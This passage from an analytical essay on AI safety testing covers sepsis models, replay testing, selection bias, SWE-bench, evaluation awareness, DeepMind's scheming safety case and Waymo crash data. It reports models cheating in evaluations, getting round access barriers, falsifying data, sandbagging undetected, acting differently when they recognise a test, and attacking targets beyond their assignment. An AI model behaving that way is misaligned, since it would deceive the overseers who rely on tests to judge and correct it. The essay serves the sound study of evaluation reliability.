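With ε = 0.00001 and m = 10,000, this is 9.5%. The test will therefore probably find no failures, and by the 3/n rule the tester will conclude that the system fails at most 0.03% of the time. But if δ is 5% and the system fails whenever the condition is present, it fails 5% of the time in real use, more than 160 times the tester's limit.

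A cleverer analysis of the same results can't fix this. Imagine a safe model that never fails and an unsafe one that fails only when the condition is present. Whenever the test misses the condition, the two models leave identical records, so the tester has to give both the same estimate, although their true failure rates are 0% and 5%. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, the average error of any estimate is no smaller than

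(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

where L is the difference between the failure rates with and without the condition. Here L is 1, and the average error is at least 1.1 percentage points. The proof is generous to the tester, since reasoning directly from the identical records gives a minimum about twice as large.

With about 300,000 tests, the tester would have a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once. That would reveal the fault but not how common it is in use. Three failures in 300,000 tests would give an estimated failure rate of 0.001%, which is 5,000 times too low. To correct the estimate, the tester would have to notice what the failures had in common, find out how often that condition occurs in use, and reweight the results.

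This is a worst-case result from a single preprint. It assumes that the unsafe model behaves exactly like the safe one whenever the condition is absent, that the tester samples at random, and that the tester has no information about the inputs in use. Srivastava says the result doesn't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. A car that drives badly in snow might also drive slightly badly in sleet, which would warn the tester. A tester who thinks of snow can also test in snow. Another proof in the preprint contains an abandoned calculation, which suggests hasty editing, but the proof of this bound is short enough to check by hand.

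Srivastava also cites a 2010 theorem by Ben-David and colleagues that limits how much worse a model can do in a new domain. The model's error rate there is at most the sum of three quantities: its error rate in the old domain, a measure of how different the two domains' inputs look to models of that kind, and the lowest combined error that any single model of that kind could achieve in both.

Researchers can estimate the difference in inputs without knowing any right answers, by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. Measuring the combined error, however, requires right answers from the new domain. This error is large if the same input needs different answers in the two domains, because no single model can then be right in both.

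In a simpler version of the theorem, where the right answers stay the same, the failure rate can rise by at most the share of test inputs one would have to replace to match the mix in real use. In the example above that share is about 5%, so the theorem allows the unsafe model's 5% failure rate. The theorem is therefore reassuring only when the two mixes are already very similar.

### The Epic sepsis model

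Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better if doctors recognise it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts for 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

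Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and its onset in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded the model's scores for patients it flagged only after a doctor had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But it measured how well the model predicted sepsis that doctors had recognised, and hospitals need most help with the sepsis that doctors miss.

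Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies of the model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

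Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but its performance still varied between sites. The table shows the results for each site with its alert threshold set low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

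| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Visits without sepsis flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Base rates alone can't explain these differences. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth. That alone should have raised the share of correct alerts from 20% to between 35% and 40%, but at Michigan it was only 13%. Wong and colleagues suggest that Michigan's patients were more complex and more often developed sepsis after admission, when it is harder to predict. A hospital that adjusted MetroHealth's results only for its own base rate could therefore have been far too optimistic.

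The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients. A hospital can do this without understanding how the model works, but it needs the staff and data to run the test.

### Models that pass the same test and then differ

Epic's model was used on different patients in different hospitals. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found that models can also behave differently in use when they are built from the same data and the same design. The researchers trained models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance choices made during training. The resulting models did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed in stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check a particular requirement, such as working equally well for different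 groups of people. The researchers found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores. Two equations with three unknowns are underspecified in the same sense, because many solutions satisfy them.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of a misleading clue in the data. When a training process is underspecified, chance can decide whether the model learns a reliable method or a shortcut. With a misleading clue, the data favor the shortcut. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink predicted cancer in the training data, so any model that did as well as possible on those data would use it, and retraining with another random seed wouldn't help.

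The models in the study are long out of date, so it can't show how much today's systems vary. But the reasoning applies to any developer who chooses a model by its score on data like the training data. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every required behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't guarantee. This remedy is more behavioural testing, and it depends on somebody thinking of the right requirements.

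### Replaying real conversations

Testers don't have to think of everything themselves if they draw the test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI. They took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the next model write the reply. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. After each release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations, so the researchers could compare the forecast with the outcome. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

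When the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction 12 times out of 13. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, did so 7 times.

Replay was less successful at predicting rates. For GPT-5.4, it was about as accurate overall as assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Replay did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

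Most of the largest errors happened because the replay software differed from the live product, and few came from changes in what users wrote. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging, because developers can fix their own software more easily than they can predict their users. But a perfect copy is hard to make when a model works with files and websites that change as it uses them.

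The study is the best public evidence on whether such tests predict rates after release, but it comes from the company whose models it tests. The researchers revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the outcomes. The comparison also uses the same grader for the forecast and the outcome, so any failure the grader can't recognise is missing from both.

The sample also leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data. It can't include requests that people will make only because the new model can do something new. A replay of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Developers could replay more of the risky conversations and reweight the results, but this helps only if the old conversations include the kind that triggers the failure.

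Replay gives a model fewer signs that it is in a test, which matters if the model behaves differently when it detects one. But outsiders would find replay hard to use because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally can't see real conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on the company's recent data. About 64% of the time, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, so an outside auditor could use them only as a rough check.

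### Silent running, drift alarms and limits on use

Developers can also run a new system silently beside the live one. It receives the same inputs at the same time, but nobody acts on its outputs. In the 2026 sepsis study, the hospitals kept calculating the old version's scores in the background after the new version began sending the alerts, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients.

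Silent testing can't show how people would respond to a system, but once they can see its output, their responses can affect the measurements. The sepsis study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered certain tests and antibiotics. An alert from the new version might have prompted those orders and so made its prediction look correct. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. They found that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the change, which makes a large distortion less likely.

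After release, a drift alarm can warn developers that use is moving away from the test. The alarm compares recent inputs or failure rates with earlier ones and alerts somebody when they differ by more than a set amount. At OpenAI, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but the variation still suggests that test results can go out of date even while the model stays the same.

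An alarm that monitors only the inputs doesn't need right answers, so it is fast and inexpensive. It would detect a sudden rise in requests written in Hindi, but not a change in tax law if people kept asking the same questions. Detecting that change requires fresh grading, with the right answers chosen by people who know about the new law.

The remaining option is to limit use to the conditions that the test covered, as some operators of driverless cars do by keeping them within certain areas. Epic recommends ignoring the new model's scores during a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available, because the scores varied too much in Epic's own tests. This avoids unreliable scores but leaves patients without a warning during that time. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in this period, so the study left them out of its accuracy figures. A developer who restricts a system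 should report both how well it works within the limits and how many people the limits exclude.

### What an update does to old evidence

An updated system may fail on inputs that the old version handled well, even if users send the same requests. The update may also lead users to send new kinds of requests. Because of underspecification, the new version may match the old one's score on the old test and still behave worse outside it.

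In OpenAI's figures, hateful content rose from 11.4 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1, fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2, and rose to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. But in 14 of 27 such comparisons between one model and the next, the rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of less than 1.5. The old rate is therefore a reasonable first guess for the new version, but a developer can't tell which rates have changed without new tests.

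The old test inputs and grading rules often remain usable, so a developer can quickly rerun the test on the new version. Evidence from the field takes much longer to replace. The four health systems in the sepsis study collected data for two to 17 months, and the results appeared about four years after Epic released that version. OpenAI's four versions of GPT-5 came into use within about seven months.

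## Whether anything is optimised against the test

A test can closely resemble real use and still mislead if someone picks the system for its score. A high score can come from a good system, from luck, or from a feature of the test that rewards the wrong thing. Picking the highest score favours all three, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. A measure becomes a poor guide once people make it their target, which economists call Goodhart's law. Users' thumbs-up votes became such a target in the GPT-4o update.

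Developers optimise against a test when they use its results to train a system or to choose between versions. Attackers do so when they search for requests that a filter misses, and red teams try to imitate that search. The model itself can also optimise against a test. Training rewards a high score however the model gets it, so a capable model may learn to exploit faults in the test, or may recognise the test and behave differently during it.

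### The best of twenty versions

Luck alone can make a developer's chosen version look much safer than it is. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a safeguard, each of which truly fails 2% of the time, and tests each on 1,000 items. If their failures are unrelated, a typical version fails about 20 items, but the counts vary by chance, and on average the best version fails only about 12. It therefore shows a failure rate of 1.2%, although it is no better than the others. As an approximation, the best version's average result is

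p − c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true failure rate, n is the number of test items, and c is about 1.9 for twenty versions. With 200 versions, the best would show about 0.9%. Larger tests reduce the error: with 100,000 items for each of the twenty versions, the best would show about 1.9%.

The usual confidence calculation doesn't account for a developer testing twenty versions and reporting only the best. If that version fails 12 times in 1,000 tests, a tester would conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1.9%, which is false. The calculation should give a false bound at most one time in twenty, but with this selection it does so more than half the time.

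Choosing the version with the best score still makes sense, because if the versions really differ, the winner is probably better than average. But the developer shouldn't trust its score, because if the developer tests the winner again on 1,000 new items, the result will average 2%.

A developer that can't get new test items can use a stricter standard. If it fixes twenty versions in advance, it can allow each one a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly instead of 5%. The upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures then rises from about 3/n to about 6/n.

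In practice, developers look at a result, change the system and test again. If each new version depends only on whether the earlier ones passed, every result doubles the number of versions that could come next. Twenty rounds could then lead to any of about a million versions, and the limit must rise to about 17/n to cover them all. A developer that reads the individual failures learns much more than pass or fail, so the limit soon becomes too high to be useful.

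### Reusing a hidden test

A holdout is test data kept apart from training. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a way to use one holdout many times. The developer can freely examine an open set of items but never sees the holdout. A program runs each new version of the model on both sets. If the results are close, the program reports only the open-set result, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they are far apart, the model has probably learned peculiarities of the open set, and the program reports the holdout result with random noise added.

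Each report of a hidden result reveals a little about the holdout, so the protection eventually runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of reports a holdout can support grows roughly with the square of its size. In safety testing, the noise can hide a failure rate of one in a thousand. The method also can't detect a shortcut that works equally well on the open and hidden items, such as flattering whoever grades the answers.

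The simplest remedy is a new test that had no part in training. OpenAI wrote one for its model GPT-6 Astra after training ended. In the test, the model is doing office work when it meets a barrier, such as an access-denied message, that it should not try to get round. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra tried to get round the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can't have memorised this test, so the improvement is more convincing than a better score on an old one. Once OpenAI uses the results to train or choose a later model, though, the test is no longer new for that model.

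Training against a test can also help. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model behaved more safely in production after the company built tests from real incidents and improved the model on them. That is plausible, because such tests contain the failures that matter. But OpenAI could only learn that the model's behaviour in production had improved by observing it outside the tests.

Outsiders seldom know how many versions a developer tried or which tests influenced training. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026 by the independent research group Transluce, describes an arrangement that might help. Transluce staff are to work at OpenAI for six weeks and examine how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

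### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Developers can optimise against a test without intending to. SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 programming problems from METR's study of maintainers. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having experts screen 1,699 problems from an older collection. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

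For the audit, OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the automatic tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular name for a function. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other flaws.

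OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 problems it audited (59.4%). It audited the hardest problems for models, so the share of flawed problems in the whole set is probably lower, but those 82 alone are 16% of the set. If no model could pass them without inside information, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months.

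Some models already had information about the test problems, which come from public software projects that many developers use as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question a model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find out what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5 was given the answers, so another model checked that its questions hadn't revealed too much.

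OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. OpenAI didn't show that memory explains all 31 solutions, or estimate how much exposure had raised scores overall. The flawed tests also lowered scores by rejecting good work. These errors make small differences between models hard to interpret, and a developer can't assume that they cancel out.

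OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found less exposure. In July 2026 it audited that set too and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also get a high score by exploiting the test while taking it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same software.

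METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours. When it left the attempts out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no results. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs.

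METR considers none of these figures robust. Scoring cheating as failure makes sense for judging whether a model did the work, but it can understate what the model could have done honestly. Scoring it as success measures something closer to a general ability to get past obstacles. More runs would narrow the ranges but wouldn't settle which way of scoring is right. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

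METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported so much bad behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It also warned that it might become more worried if later models show far fewer faults, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Visible misbehaviour would fall if training had made a model behave better, but it would also fall if training had removed only the misbehaviour that the developer's monitors catch. METR says that choosing between these explanations requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which pre-release testing doesn't usually include.

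### How often models recognise a test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

More recent figures are often higher. According to OpenAI, Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo said that, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and there was so little time for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was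 aligned.

Anthropic uses signals from inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge concluded that awareness of the test had shaped something the model chose to do in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits. Earlier Anthropic models scored 32% to 36%. These percentages aren't comparable with Apollo's, because a model can mention a test without acting differently, or act on awareness it never mentions. As cheema complains, Anthropic doesn't report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

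Testers could discard the results of tests a model had recognised if they knew which ones those were, but models don't always write down what they have recognised. If a model recognises a random half of its tests, a clean run of 1,000 counts as a clean run of 500, and the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%, which many developers could accept. But the tests that offer the best opportunity to misbehave may also be the easiest to recognise. If a model recognised every one of those, even a million clean results on them would be no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

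OpenAI compares tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded to tests whose questions it saw in training. The comparison is good, but the two problems don't always have the same fix. New questions usually solve memorisation, but they won't stop the model from recognising a test if they look as artificial as the old ones.

Tests that look more like real work help. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra. Its reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original work. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is fair evidence that awareness the models wrote down doesn't explain the improvement, but weaker evidence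 about unwritten awareness, because OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

People usually worry that a model will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that supports this worry for one model. The researcher gave two Anthropic models a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Nothing else changed, so the sentence caused the drop in Fable 5.2 unless it was due to chance. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, mostly with one task, and calls it very tentative.

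Suppressing one of Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals of being tested moderately increased its misaligned behaviour, according to Anthropic's report on the model, as quoted in a discussion thread by Ivanov.

OpenAI found the opposite pattern when its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in the test with barriers at work and in similar situations in real coding sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected the barriers less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions.

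The models' behaviour seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognised it as a test. They respected the barrier in 46.1% of all test runs. The rate was 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they thought the warning was the malicious instruction. The guess may not have caused all of this difference, since clearer scenarios could have produced both better guesses and better behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen also say that they could only roughly match tests to real sessions.

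OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) concludes that awareness can make a test overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour, but that the scores were still useful for ranking models. That seems reasonable for these six models, but it is less safe to assume for models that respond to tests as differently as Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 did.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In the AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs in which the instructions did not mention internet access. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would behave in real use. But the institute points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described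 parts of a real environment as simulated, then acted outside their task. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is being tested may therefore still do harm in real use.

### DeepMind's argument that its model can't scheme

If a model might behave well only in tests, a developer can try to show that it isn't capable enough to deceive anyone. Google DeepMind made such an argument in 2025, claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, was unable to cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims that the developer doesn't want).

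DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (a basic grasp of what it is and how people are overseeing it) and the stealth of a highly skilled human. It then used tests on simplified tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to prove that the model has good intentions.

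Six outside reviewers examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and explaining it clearly, but found little support for the claim that severe harm requires so much stealth. Software failures have caused great damage without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

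The CrowdStrike example is strong because it shows that a single accepted change can do enormous damage, so a scheming model might need to escape notice only once. Knight Capital is a weaker example because the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, and a model that planned such damage would still have to get its change accepted.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it could).

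This objection has less force against a weak model. To deliberately fail a varied set of tests without arousing suspicion, a model needs some of the awareness and stealth that the tests measure. If it plainly lacks them, it probably isn't sandbagging. But this reasoning fails once models can sandbag undetected, and some now can. OpenAI reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform strategically, could do so without its monitors noticing. DeepMind's conclusion may well have been right for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the same low scores wouldn't justify as much trust in a later model.

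The reviewers also wanted DeepMind to state what would make the argument invalid, since companies are trying to improve some of the abilities it assumes are missing. They concluded that behavioural testing alone can't justify a decision with such high stakes. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review's main text records no reply to the objections.

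### When nothing is optimised against the test

Testers can still presume that a system isn't adjusting its behaviour for a test if nothing in its inputs could identify one. Graham's filter gives a message the same score whether it comes from a test set or a real inbox. A sepsis model works from patient records, which look much the same in a study as on the ward. Narrow systems like these can't detect a test, but their developers can still optimise against it by picking the best-scoring of twenty versions.

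A weak general model may also be unable to work out that it is being tested, unless the test itself reveals this. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten mostly older models had to choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by an average of 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

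A tester can check whether a model's belief that it is being tested affects the results by running the same tests with and without a sentence saying that they are tests. A large difference shows that it does. A small difference is harder to interpret, because a model that had already recognised the test would learn nothing from the sentence. For the most capable general models, the evidence from 2026 is strong enough that developers should assume the model recognises tests unless they can show otherwise.

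Pressure from the developer is easier to rule out. Someone outside the development team can keep the final test, run it once on the version the team has chosen, and record the result whatever it is. If that version fails and the team fixes it, the second attempt needs new test items or a stricter standard, because retesting on the same items begins to select versions by their results on those items.

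## Driverless cars and other reliability targets without an attacker

Driverless cars provide the fullest example of a safety claim based on counting failures. A car's software runs the same way on a test drive as on a paid trip, and other people on the road seldom look for its weaknesses. The main difficulty is that the worst failures are rare.

### How many miles would be enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars match that rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

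Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far longer, because the tester has to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)². At the human rate that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would show that the cars match the human injury rate. Google's fleet of 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could demonstrate a low enough death rate by test-driving before the cars went into use.

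A safety researcher objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that this calculation considers only the miles a car has driven. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the researcher would rather ask how much the driving adds to the confidence the developers already had. This approach is more realistic, but as the researcher concedes, strong claims remain hard to prove, and the answer depends heavily on the earlier confidence.

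Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) gives a total of over 220 million by the end of March, so the cars drove up to 4 million miles a week between those dates. They probably passed 275 million in July.

That doesn't settle whether they are less deadly than human drivers. The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, since it includes freeways, lorries and motorcycles.

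### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes happen often enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These counts are calculated from the reductions that Waymo publishes, and the ranges leave out any uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
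|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's largest advantage is at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of the expected 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The advantage is much smaller in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so some of the front-to-rear crashes may be other drivers running into a Waymo.

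Some results are still too uncertain to use. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag. Human drivers would have had about 13, but the difference could easily be chance. Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, where its cars had none. Human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, so cars no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

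Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The company's summary of one paper, which covers 56.7 million miles, gives similar results: 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections.

These totals combine many versions of the software. An example on Waymo's site gives 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million miles, which leaves about 46 in the next 200 million. The rate per mile roughly halved, though changes in the mix of cities or the counting rules may explain part of the drop. A long record is good evidence about the company's cars in general, but it can't rule out a new fault in the latest version.

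### Whether the human benchmark is fair

Waymo has to report even minor crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, but many human drivers never report theirs to the police. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, though it acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. Without this correction, the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction is still 74%, compared with 82% with the correction.

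The choice of unit can also mislead. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts its own crashes per car, so it compares them with the number of human-driven cars in crashes. Using the number of human crashes instead would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

A more serious objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober drivers drive. This comparison is reasonable for public policy, but less helpful to a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If the share were the same for crashes with serious injuries, removing the alcohol-related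 ones would still leave about 34 expected crashes, compared with Waymo's 3.

Analysts quoted by Quartz point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's benchmark partly accounts for this by using human crashes from the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage give only annual averages. The results support claims only about the five cities studied, and since none of them gets much snow, they don't show how the cars would do in it.

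Waymo's own staff do the analysis, but outsiders can check it because the company publishes its mileage and a list that matches each crash to the report filed with the regulator.

### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo avoids many untested conditions by operating its cars only in approved areas, and it builds up evidence city by city. Its cars have driven 92.1 million miles in Phoenix but only 8.6 million in Atlanta, and too few on freeways to report a comparison.

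The results so far suggest that this expansion has not made the cars much less safe. Human drivers' injury crash rates vary more than threefold across the five cities, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's range only from 0.52 to 0.86. But Waymo chose which cities to enter and when, so these results don't guarantee that its cars will do well in a sixth.

After a failure, Waymo can also narrow the conditions in which its cars are approved to drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road on 20 April 2026. The software could let a car slow down and then drive into the water. According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps for every affected car by the end of that day, while a permanent remedy was still in development.

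### Cars that drove past school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains why. An older feature made the cars move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known trouble with school buses until a 20 August software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could wrongly determine that a car was blocking the bus and make it drive on.

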